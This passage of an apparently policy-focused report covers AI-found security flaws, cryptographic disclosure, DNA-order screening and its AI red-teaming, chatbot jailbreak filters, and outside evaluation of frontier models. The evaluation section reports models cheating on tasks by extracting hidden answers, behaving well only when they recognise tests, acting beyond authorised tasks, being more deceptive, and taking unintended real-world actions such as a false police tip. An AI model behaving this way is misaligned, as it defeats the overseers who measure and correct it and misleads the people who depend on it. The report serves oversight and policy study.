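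The queue had grown much longer by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes, or about 800 new findings for every fix. When fixes are this slow, a model that searches faster only makes the queue longer.

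VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest, and its comparison is harsher than the data justify. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and concluded that part of the criticism rested on a misreading. The ledger covers only open-source software, and outsiders can't count the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Some open-source maintainers also fix flaws without announcing them, which makes the ledger's total too low. Its records are not very reliable either. In September, VulnCheck found that the ledger's lists disagreed with one another and did not support a claim of 421 fixes.

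The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic says the share of checked findings that prove valid rose from 90.8% to 94.2%. VulnCheck questions how Anthropic counted the 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that it withdrew. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports (56%) were not vulnerabilities. Both figures could be correct, because a report can describe a real mistake in the code that the maintainers don't regard as a security problem. A volunteer still has to spend time on each report to decide whether it is one.

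The obvious remedy is to pay for repairs as well as searches. Anthropic has supported a project at the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers deal with bug reports. Red Hat, the software company owned by IBM, has gone further with a project called Lightwell. Poireault (2026) reports in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* that Lightwell had fixed 400 flaws by October. That is nearly twice as many as the Glasswing ledger showed a month later, although the two projects may count repairs differently. An AI laboratory need not repair the flaws it finds, but if it finds thousands, it should help pay the people who do.

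### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The same problem is harder in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. Engineers can often fix a programming mistake in days, but when the mathematics itself is weak, every website, bank and phone that uses it has to switch methods. Many organisations had already begun moving to "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand future quantum computers, when AI models started finding cryptographic weaknesses.

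The laboratories published some of these findings and kept others secret:

- On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two advances made with Mythos Preview. Neither affected any system in use.
- On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical result about lattices, a type of mathematics behind leading post-quantum methods. It had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government.
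- On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They did not say which.
- On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had each found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), says the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

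Withholding the methods is reasonable while vulnerable systems remain in use, and it follows the usual practice for software flaws. But outsiders then cannot check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the laboratories and the government had been talking privately since the summer, so the public learned of the problem months after the talks began.

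Secrecy also made the warning confusing. On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move immediately, while a joint statement from the agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) explains that it was unclear at first whether the agencies meant Anthropic's published work on lattices or something else. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that the price of bitcoin fell sharply. With the lattice result, by contrast, independent cryptographers could read the work and say that the attack was not practical.

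The agencies' two messages are compatible, because data can be at risk before anyone is able to read it. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this problem as a simple inequality. If s is the number of years that data must stay secret, m the number of years needed to change systems, and t the number of years until an adversary can break the old method, some data will be exposed when:

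s + m > t

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, a hospital needs 4 years to change its systems, and an adversary will break the old method in 12 years. Records sent during the last two years before the change will be exposed, because they must stay secret beyond year 12. If the hospital finishes in one year, the last records sent under the old method need to stay secret only until year 11, so they are safe. A warning years before the attack therefore helps, as long as it persuades people to change sooner.

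### Whether to slow the research

The US government has also tried to slow the discoveries. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. They said the agency was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind, and a requirement that it see significant findings first. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

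Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, made the opposing case on 4 December in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). The companies cited it in their statement the next day. Goldwasser welcomes careful disclosure and closer cooperation with security agencies but opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptographic methods earn trust by surviving attempts to break them and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that. The cryptographer Matthew Green made a related point in July, saying that this is a good time for AI to become skilled at testing cryptographic methods because the world is choosing new ones now (quoted in Willison,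 2026).

Whether a pause would help defenders depends on how an adversary is most likely to learn of a weakness. A pause would leave less to steal from American laboratories, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal such findings. But if the adversary would find the weakness with its own models, a pause would only deprive defenders of advance warning. Theft is a serious risk, but better security at the laboratories would reduce it without giving up the research.

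The proposal for a first look deserves more suspicion than the pause. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years because it was useful. But the government also needs the NSA's expertise, and VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency able to test the top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The laboratories have so far informed both the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Requiring them to keep informing both at the same time would let the government use the NSA's expertise without letting the agency alone decide whether anyone else hears of a weakness.

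## Who should screen DNA orders and hold the hazardous details

AI companies can publish their cryptographic findings once the vulnerable systems are gone, but DNA manufacturers have a longer-lasting secrecy problem because a dangerous virus stays dangerous. A full description of what their screening checks for and misses could help someone do harm. Without one, outsiders struggle to judge whether the screening works.

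### How a manufacturer screens an order

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA sends its sequence to a manufacturer as a string of letters, and the DNA arrives by post. In between, a company that screens does roughly the following:

1. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. If it finds a close match, a trained reviewer works out what the sequence does. Dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so some matches mean nothing.
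3. The company checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the sequence.
4. It fills the order, asks for more information or refuses. It may also report a suspicious order to the authorities.

Laboratories can also pass DNA on to others after delivery. US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that they check the recipient and keep a record when they transfer a sequence of concern.

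Malicious orders are extremely rare, so nearly every flag concerns an honest scientist. Suppose a company receives a million orders, ten of them from people who intend harm. If the software flags all ten and 1% of the rest, only about one flag in a thousand is a real threat. Many of the other flags are correct about the DNA, because a vaccine researcher, for example, may need part of a dangerous virus. Since the software can identify only what was ordered, someone has to check the customer to establish why. The manufacturer deals with the customer, so it has to take part in screening even if somebody else builds the software.

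### Who pays for screening

The manufacturer usually pays, and most of the expense comes from people rather than software. If s is the software cost per order, f the share of orders flagged and c the cost of investigating a flag:

screening cost per order = s + f × c

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs €100, though it notes that some companies now report about $20. At €100 per check and with free software, screening adds an average of €1 per order if 1% of orders are flagged, and €5 if 5% are. False alarms therefore cost the manufacturer money, while a missed threat mostly harms other people.

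At €1 per order, a company that handles 500,000 orders a year would spend €500,000 on screening. A rival that skips it can charge less and ship sooner. RAND warns that customers may move to suppliers or countries with weaker checks, which discourages even companies that believe in screening. OpenAI faced similar pressure over its text watermark, when it feared losing users to competitors without one.

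In June 2026 several leaders of DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for a law to make screening mandatory, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, an American think tank that helped organise the letter. Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to sign, since a law would impose the same costs on their cheaper rivals. The AI executives were supporting a duty that would fall mainly on another industry. Neither fact makes the proposal wrong, and the manufacturers' support is evidence that a developer may welcome compulsory detection when its competitors have to do it too.

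RAND estimated what three policies would be worth to the EU over ten years, after subtracting their costs:

| Policy | Average net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory screening | €4.6 billion |

The mandatory policy produces about €6 of benefits for each euro of cost, which implies costs of roughly €0.9 billion a year, including the cost of research that scientists delay, change or move abroad. The benefits depend on guesses about how often rare disasters would happen and how much harm they would do, so the exact amounts are very uncertain. The ranking of the three policies is more reliable because RAND used the same model for all of them. Sentinel Bio, a funder that campaigns for DNA screening, helped pay for the RAND study.

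### Who builds the screen

Manufacturers' main options are to write their own screening software, buy it from a specialist such as Aclid or Battelle, or use a free tool from a nonprofit. The 2024 US framework left the choice to them, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The policy that replaced the framework in November 2026 requires a screener that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified.

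An in-house screening tool keeps customers' orders inside the company, which matters because a sequence can reveal an unreleased drug. The company can also combine the screening result with what it knows about the customer. But each company then has to keep up with new hazards alone, and outsiders can't easily tell a good tool from a poor one.

A commercial vendor can spread that work over many clients. It also has a conflict of interest, like an auditor paid by the company it audits. Manufacturers want few false alarms, so a vendor can make its product more attractive by flagging fewer orders. In the example above, cutting the flag rate from 1% to 0.5% would save the manufacturer €250,000 a year. The manufacturer might never find out if the change also let a dangerous order through.

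The Common Mechanism is a free, open-source tool from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. It checks a DNA order for matches to hazardous sequences, compares the order with public databases to see which organism it most resembles, and then looks for harmless explanations that could clear a flagged order. Any specialist can inspect the program, and manufacturers can run it on their own computers, so IBBIS never sees the orders.

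SecureDNA, a Swiss nonprofit foundation, also offers free screening but keeps much more secret. It can check a manufacturer's order without seeing the order or revealing its list of hazards.

| Screen | Who can read the order | Who can read the hazard list | Who pays for the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house tool | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Commercial tool | Manufacturer, and the vendor if it runs the software | Vendor | Manufacturer |
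| Common Mechanism | Manufacturer | Anyone | IBBIS's donors |
| SecureDNA | Manufacturer | SecureDNA's curators | SecureDNA's donors |

The free tools weaken the argument that small manufacturers can't afford to screen orders, although these companies still have to pay reviewers. Donors could also stop funding a tool, and manufacturers that relied on it would then need a replacement quickly.

### Checking an order without reading it

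SecureDNA's method resembles putting a message in a locked box, having someone else add a lock, and then removing your own. In a small example of the arithmetic, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 32 becomes 9.

1. The manufacturer's computer converts a short piece of the order into a number by a fixed rule. Suppose the number is 2. The computer raises it to a secret random power, here 3, and sends the result, 8.
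2. SecureDNA's key servers raise 8 to their own secret power, 5, which gives 16. No server holds the whole key. One calculates 8² and gets 18, another calculates 8³ and gets 6, and multiplying 18 by 6 gives 16 again.
3. The manufacturer removes its own lock by raising 16 to the power 4, which gives 9. This works because these powers repeat every 11 steps, so 3 × 4 = 12 has the same effect as 1.
4. The hazard database contains numbers that SecureDNA has already locked with the same key. If 9 is among them, the piece matches a hazard.

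Raising 2 directly to the power 5 also gives 9, but the key servers never saw the 2 and the manufacturer never saw the 5. In general, if H(x) is the number for a piece of DNA x, r the manufacturer's random power and k the servers' key:

H(x) → H(x)^r → H(x)^(rk) → H(x)^k

Real systems use numbers so large that recovering r or k is impractical. A thief who copied the database would get locked numbers rather than the dangerous sequences. If an order matches, the manufacturer learns which hazard it matched, because its reviewer needs that information to judge the order.

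The design reduces the need for people to trust one another but does not eliminate it. A customer whose order SecureDNA wrongly flags cannot examine the list to see why, and an outside scientist cannot check it for omissions. Any service that answers queries also gives away a little information with each answer, so SecureDNA has to know who its users are and limit what they can ask, as Google does with its watermark detector.

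### How much to publish

An open screening tool such as the Common Mechanism reveals little about most hazards, because governments publish lists of regulated pathogens and scientists have put many of the genomes in public databases. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for a hazard that few people know about, because adding it to an open list would make the discovery public.

Information about which screens work poorly is also sensitive. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio set out four goals for 2030. One is "strategic ambiguity", meaning a malicious buyer can't easily find out which suppliers might let an order through. The other three are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, that 90% correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, and that legitimate customers can still get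 DNA cheaply and easily.

This goal conflicts with the usual remedy for poor detectors, which is to publish each company's error rates. Doing so would have exposed Workado's exaggerated claims about its AI-text detector, and it would put pressure on companies whose watermarks are fragile. A similar table for DNA suppliers would help honest buyers decide whom to trust, but dishonest buyers could use it to find the suppliers most likely to miss a dangerous order.

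The value of keeping secret which DNA suppliers screen orders depends on how many do. If 80% screen perfectly and a malicious buyer picks a supplier at random, the order has a 20% chance of getting through. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid the risk of rejection by ordering from one of them. If every supplier screened well, knowing how they differed would be nearly worthless to the buyer. Secrecy about weak suppliers is therefore most useful as a temporary measure while a government brings them up to standard.

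A sensible compromise is for a public tester to publish its minimum standard and the names of the tools that pass, but send the details of what a tool missed only to its maker and the authorities. The new US policy is close to this. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Publishing the list gives up some ambiguity, but buyers need it to follow the rules. The public has to trust a tester whose detailed results it can't see, so a second laboratory with clearance should repeat some of the tests.

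### Microsoft's test of AI-designed proteins

The best-documented test of DNA screening began in 2023, when Microsoft researchers asked whether AI could change a dangerous protein enough that screening software would no longer recognise it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025) reported the results in *Science*. Its twelve authors included staff of DNA manufacturers, screening companies and IBBIS.

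Researchers used open-source AI software to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. Thousands of variants passed undetected, according to Microsoft's summary of the study, though some systems did much better than others.

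The researchers told the tools' makers about the problem before publishing it, and together they wrote and installed updates. In a second trial, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences on average, GlobalSpec reports. The team described the work publicly in December 2024, when the updates were already in use, and the Science paper followed in October 2025. Finding and fixing the weakness therefore took no more than two years, including the time needed to design the study. This is slow by the standards of antivirus software, but the tools' makers had to learn to recognise a new kind of target.

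The 97% covers only the variants that computer models rated most likely to keep the original protein's function, not all 75,000. The models may have overrated some variants that do nothing and underrated some that work. The 97% is also a true positive rate, so it does not measure how many more harmless orders the updated tools would send to a human reviewer.

Customer checks can catch some of the dangerous orders that the software misses. If they stopped four in five illegitimate buyers, independently of the software, only 0.6% of dangerous orders would pass both. But the manufacturer has to check every customer, because a company that investigates customers only after the software finds a match will not catch the orders the software misses.

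In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested the four updated tools on much shorter pieces of redesigned sequences. Two of these leading tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the shortest order the new US policy covers, without further changes. The other two needed more work to do well at that length, and improved after an upgrade. Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author of the original study, so someone with no ties to Microsoft or that study should repeat the test.

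The study also shows the limits of comparing orders with a list. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting dangerous proteins that do not yet exist is a significant future challenge. The follow-up also calls for urgent work on other approaches. IDT, a DNA manufacturer, highlights the study's recommendation that governments fund continuing assessments of screening tools. Manufacturers would benefit from that spending, but it is hard to see who else would pay for regular tests when customers don't notice the threat.

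### Who may see the study's data

Without the study's data and methods, other scientists would have had to take its result on trust, but publishing everything would have given anyone access to thousands of sequences that had got past screening.

The team gave the sensitive material to IBBIS, which sorts it into levels by how dangerous it could be. Researchers apply to IBBIS for access, and IBBIS checks their identity, institution and purpose. More hazardous material requires stronger reasons and a signed agreement limiting its use. Microsoft funded IBBIS to run this arrangement long term, and the journal Science accepted the arrangement in place of full publication.

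Letting IBBIS decide who sees the hazardous details is much better than letting Microsoft decide, since Microsoft might hesitate to help someone who wanted to criticise its work. But IBBIS has its own interests. It distributes a screening tool, the Common Mechanism, one of its staff helped write the paper, and Microsoft's money supports its role as gatekeeper. An applicant who wants to show that the Common Mechanism performs badly should be able to appeal a refusal to someone outside IBBIS. The arrangement would also be easier to trust if IBBIS regularly published how many applications it received and refused, which would reveal nothing hazardous.

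### Safeguards in biological design tools

When the Microsoft study appeared, Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that screening would always struggle with disguised sequences and that safeguards belonged in the AI systems themselves. Adam Clore, a co-author who works at IDT, replied that DNA manufacturing is easier to supervise because a few companies make most of the DNA, while many people can build or alter an AI model.

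Clore's argument is persuasive for biological design tools, many of which university groups release with open weights. The developers of these tools have one good opportunity to act, before release. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, then confirmed that the model performed poorly on such viruses. This precaution needs no filter or monitoring, but it makes the model less useful for developing vaccines, and the developers cannot control what others do with an open model after its release.

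Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio watermark for AI-designed proteins has the same coverage problem as image watermarks, because a manufacturer learns nothing from it about designs made with tools that don't use it. For now, DNA screening is useful whichever tool produced the design, and a design tool's own safeguards can reduce the number of dangerous designs that reach screening.

### Filters in general-purpose AI models

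Chatbots raise a different concern, since they could explain biological procedures to someone without the necessary training. The companies that run closed models can respond by monitoring conversations. Anthropic published one such system in early 2025, called Constitutional Classifiers:

1. Staff write a list of rules describing which topics are dangerous and which nearby topics are acceptable.
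2. An AI model uses the rules to generate a large number of example questions and answers.
3. Anthropic trains two filters on the examples. One checks what the user asks, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 artificial attempts to get harmful answers, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million, and required about 24% more computation. Anthropic judged this acceptable and began using filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

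Anthropic ran these tests on its own filter, but it also invited the public to try to defeat a demonstration version that February. Four participants got past all eight levels, and Anthropic paid them and published the outcome. The contest revealed weaknesses that the automated tests had not, which supports outside testing but doesn't show that an outsider should build the filter. A filter has to read every conversation and interrupt the model in real time, and only the company running the model can let it do that. Users would also have good reason to object if the company sent all their conversations to another organisation.

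Such filters can also hinder legitimate scientists, because much of the knowledge needed to stop a virus is about how it spreads. A company can exempt approved researchers, but it then has to vet them much as DNA manufacturers already vet their customers, and it lacks the manufacturers' experience.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Before a company decides how strong its filters should be, somebody has to measure what the model knows. Measuring that takes expertise in virology, which AI companies have little of. SecureBio, a US nonprofit that also tests models for Anthropic, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety and other researchers. It was published in April 2025.

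The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. Specialists wrote the questions, and the answers are hard to find online. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must select every correct one and no others. A question with five statements has 32 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on test questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions in their areas. Models have become far more capable since then, so o3's score is now a record of how early they passed the experts.

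A high score is a reason for concern but does not prove that a model could guide a beginner through an experiment. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, equipment and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. The experts do this work successfully but scored low, so the test measures something different from practical competence. A company can still use it to find out when its model has knowledge that few specialists share, which is a good time to strengthen the filters.

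The authors share the questions only with selected AI developers and researchers, because the questions touch on sensitive knowledge and a model that had seen the answers in training would get a meaningless score. Testers still need the developer to provide a version of the model without filters, since if a filter blocks the questions, the results reflect the filter and not the model. For this test, it makes most sense for outside specialists to write the questions and for the developer to supply the access.

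### The law in the United States

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Science. Federally funded scientists will therefore not face all of its requirements until October 2027.

The most important change is that NIST will now verify the screeners. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. Suppliers must also check their customers' identities and keep records for at least eight years. According to NTI, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. A supplier therefore can't quietly ignore a flag to keep a valuable customer.

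The penalties fall largely on the buyers. A research institution can lose its federal funding immediately for a violation and be barred from more for up to five years. One scientist's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to police their own purchasing. Wang reports that Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who co-founded SecureDNA, welcomes the policy but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

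The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, which must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones. Gronvall also sees screening as only one of many protections and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

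NIST may struggle to do its part because the deadlines are short and its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is certain. With too few testers, the verification system could delay good tools or approve weak ones, and either would undermine the main improvement over the 2024 framework.

Because the policy works through federal funding, it leaves out suppliers that serve only private customers, but Congress could include them. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding regulations. According to PolicyRisk's summary, suppliers would need to have their screening assessed and audited, and companies could face civil penalties of up to $750,000. NTI wants Congress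 to combine the bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences. A statute would also last longer than the current policy, which a future president could change.

### The law in the EU and the UK

No EU law requires DNA screening. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (December 2025), a proposed regulation, argues that different or missing national rules raise costs, weaken prevention and leave companies competing on unequal terms. It would make sellers, including online marketplaces, verify customers and their need for each purchase, refuse and report suspicious transactions, and keep records for three years, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Laboratories and universities that pass on the regulated material would have similar duties. EU governments were still discussing the regulation in September 2026, according to Council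 papers listed by the Austrian Parliament.

The UK published voluntary screening guidelines for DNA companies in October 2024, according to Science|Business' *EU urged to consider DNA order screening to prevent an engineered pandemic*.

| | Who must screen | Who checks the screeners |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers to federally funded researchers, in stages until October 2027 | NIST |
| EU | Nobody yet; all sellers of listed products under the proposed regulation | National authorities, under the proposal |
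| UK | Nobody; guidelines ask companies to do so | No compulsory check |

The EU proposal would cover private customers, whom the US policy leaves out, but the US has gone further in deciding how to test the software. RAND suggests a similar division of work for Europe, in which the Commission's Joint Research Centre could set technical standards while national agencies inspect companies. If the US and the EU chose different standards, a manufacturer selling in both markets might have to run two screens and investigate both sets of false alarms.

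American rules may affect foreign suppliers before their own governments act. Hopkins argues that these companies may adopt screening to keep access to the US market, without waiting for an international agreement. This is plausible for large exporters, which would gain little by running a separate unscreened service. A supplier with no American customers would lack this incentive, and only a law in its own country could make it screen.

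## Whether outside evaluators of frontier AI can be independent

Outside specialists wrote the Virology Capabilities Test and needed little from developers beyond a version of the model without filters. Other evaluations need much more, including company records and unreleased models, so evaluators depend on the companies they judge even when those companies don't pay them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators can see more than outsiders could before, but the developer still decides how much they see and can remove confidential evidence from what they publish.

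### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator first needs the right version of the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version without guardrails. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon". This is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and the result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating:

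| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

For example, suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, completes 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the 8 attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of its own three estimates robust. An evaluator therefore needs to read what the model did as well as its score, and that takes time. Outside reviewers' access before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

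Records of the model's work inside the company are useful for finding rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a share q of its tasks, an evaluator who examines n randomly chosen records has this chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model tries to get around its restrictions in one task out of 10,000, an evaluator has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one attempt in 1,000 records and a 95% chance in 30,000. Test results are less useful than records of real work if the model can tell tests from real work. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, calls this ability "evaluation awareness". If the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, the evaluator needs about 300,000 test records for the same 95% chance. Apollo argues that evaluators should also be able to examine a model's internal workings,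 which requires the weights or a tool that reads them.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and it arranged tests of GPT-5 for skills such as hacking and planning laboratory work. But many outside evaluations tested the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, gives three reasons why such testing is too late or too narrow.

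Companies often use a model internally long before they release it. During that time, a model with harmful aims could set up unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs and what staff do after an alarm. Apollo cites METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report on this point. The third reason is evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well in a final test may have recognised that it was being tested.

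Apollo's best example is the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have prevented it. Apollo would gain work if companies accepted its argument, since it had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

METR came to a similar view from its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model with fewer visible faults might be better behaved, or it might have learned to hide them. METR said that evaluators cannot distinguish these cases with a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

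Apollo Research concedes that developers have far more context and expertise about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly acquire. But it argues that outsiders can specialise in detecting scheming, which is not central to making a product, and can apply what they learn at one company to the next. Outsiders can also make a developer's safety claim more credible by examining secret records and publishing only their conclusion.

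### How well developers have checked themselves

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can act on poor results from its own tests. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

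Giving up the launch of a flagship model is expensive, so this is good evidence that developers don't always ignore inconvenient results. It can't show how often their tests miss a problem, because developers can't announce a problem they didn't find.

Anthropic was slow to notice a problem that its tests were not designed to detect. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the company took two months to detect and report it. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but they called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

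The two cases differ in what prompted the company to look. OpenAI had already chosen a standard, and the planned release forced it to decide whether the model met that standard. Nobody at Anthropic was asking about the police website, so someone had to find the tip in the records of what the model had done. An embedded evaluator with access to those records could search them independently. But independence doesn't make a tester careful, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when agents in its hacking test acted against real people.

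### From promises to agreements

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would go ahead without waiting for its competitors. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

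Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could do that without giving anyone employee-like access, so the accord is easier to satisfy than Altman's promise.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) sharply disputes the bank comparison. A bank supervisor has a government's authority, whereas Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial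 auditors.

Gyges is right about authority, and disclosing a friendship does not remove its influence. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR had already criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports that spring, and it questioned another in November.

The right to publish was hard to settle. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared embedded staff could take secrets to their competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at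 one company from working at another at the same time.

Two days later, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the arrangement covers six evaluators and does not let Anthropic veto publication of their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped write the virology test, and with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

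The Accenture partnership is the largest of these by announced spending. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses and test their safeguards. Accenture earns money helping businesses adopt AI. This work gives it useful knowledge of how businesses use AI, but it also means Accenture benefits when AI products sell, so it is not an independent party in the sense used here.

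OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
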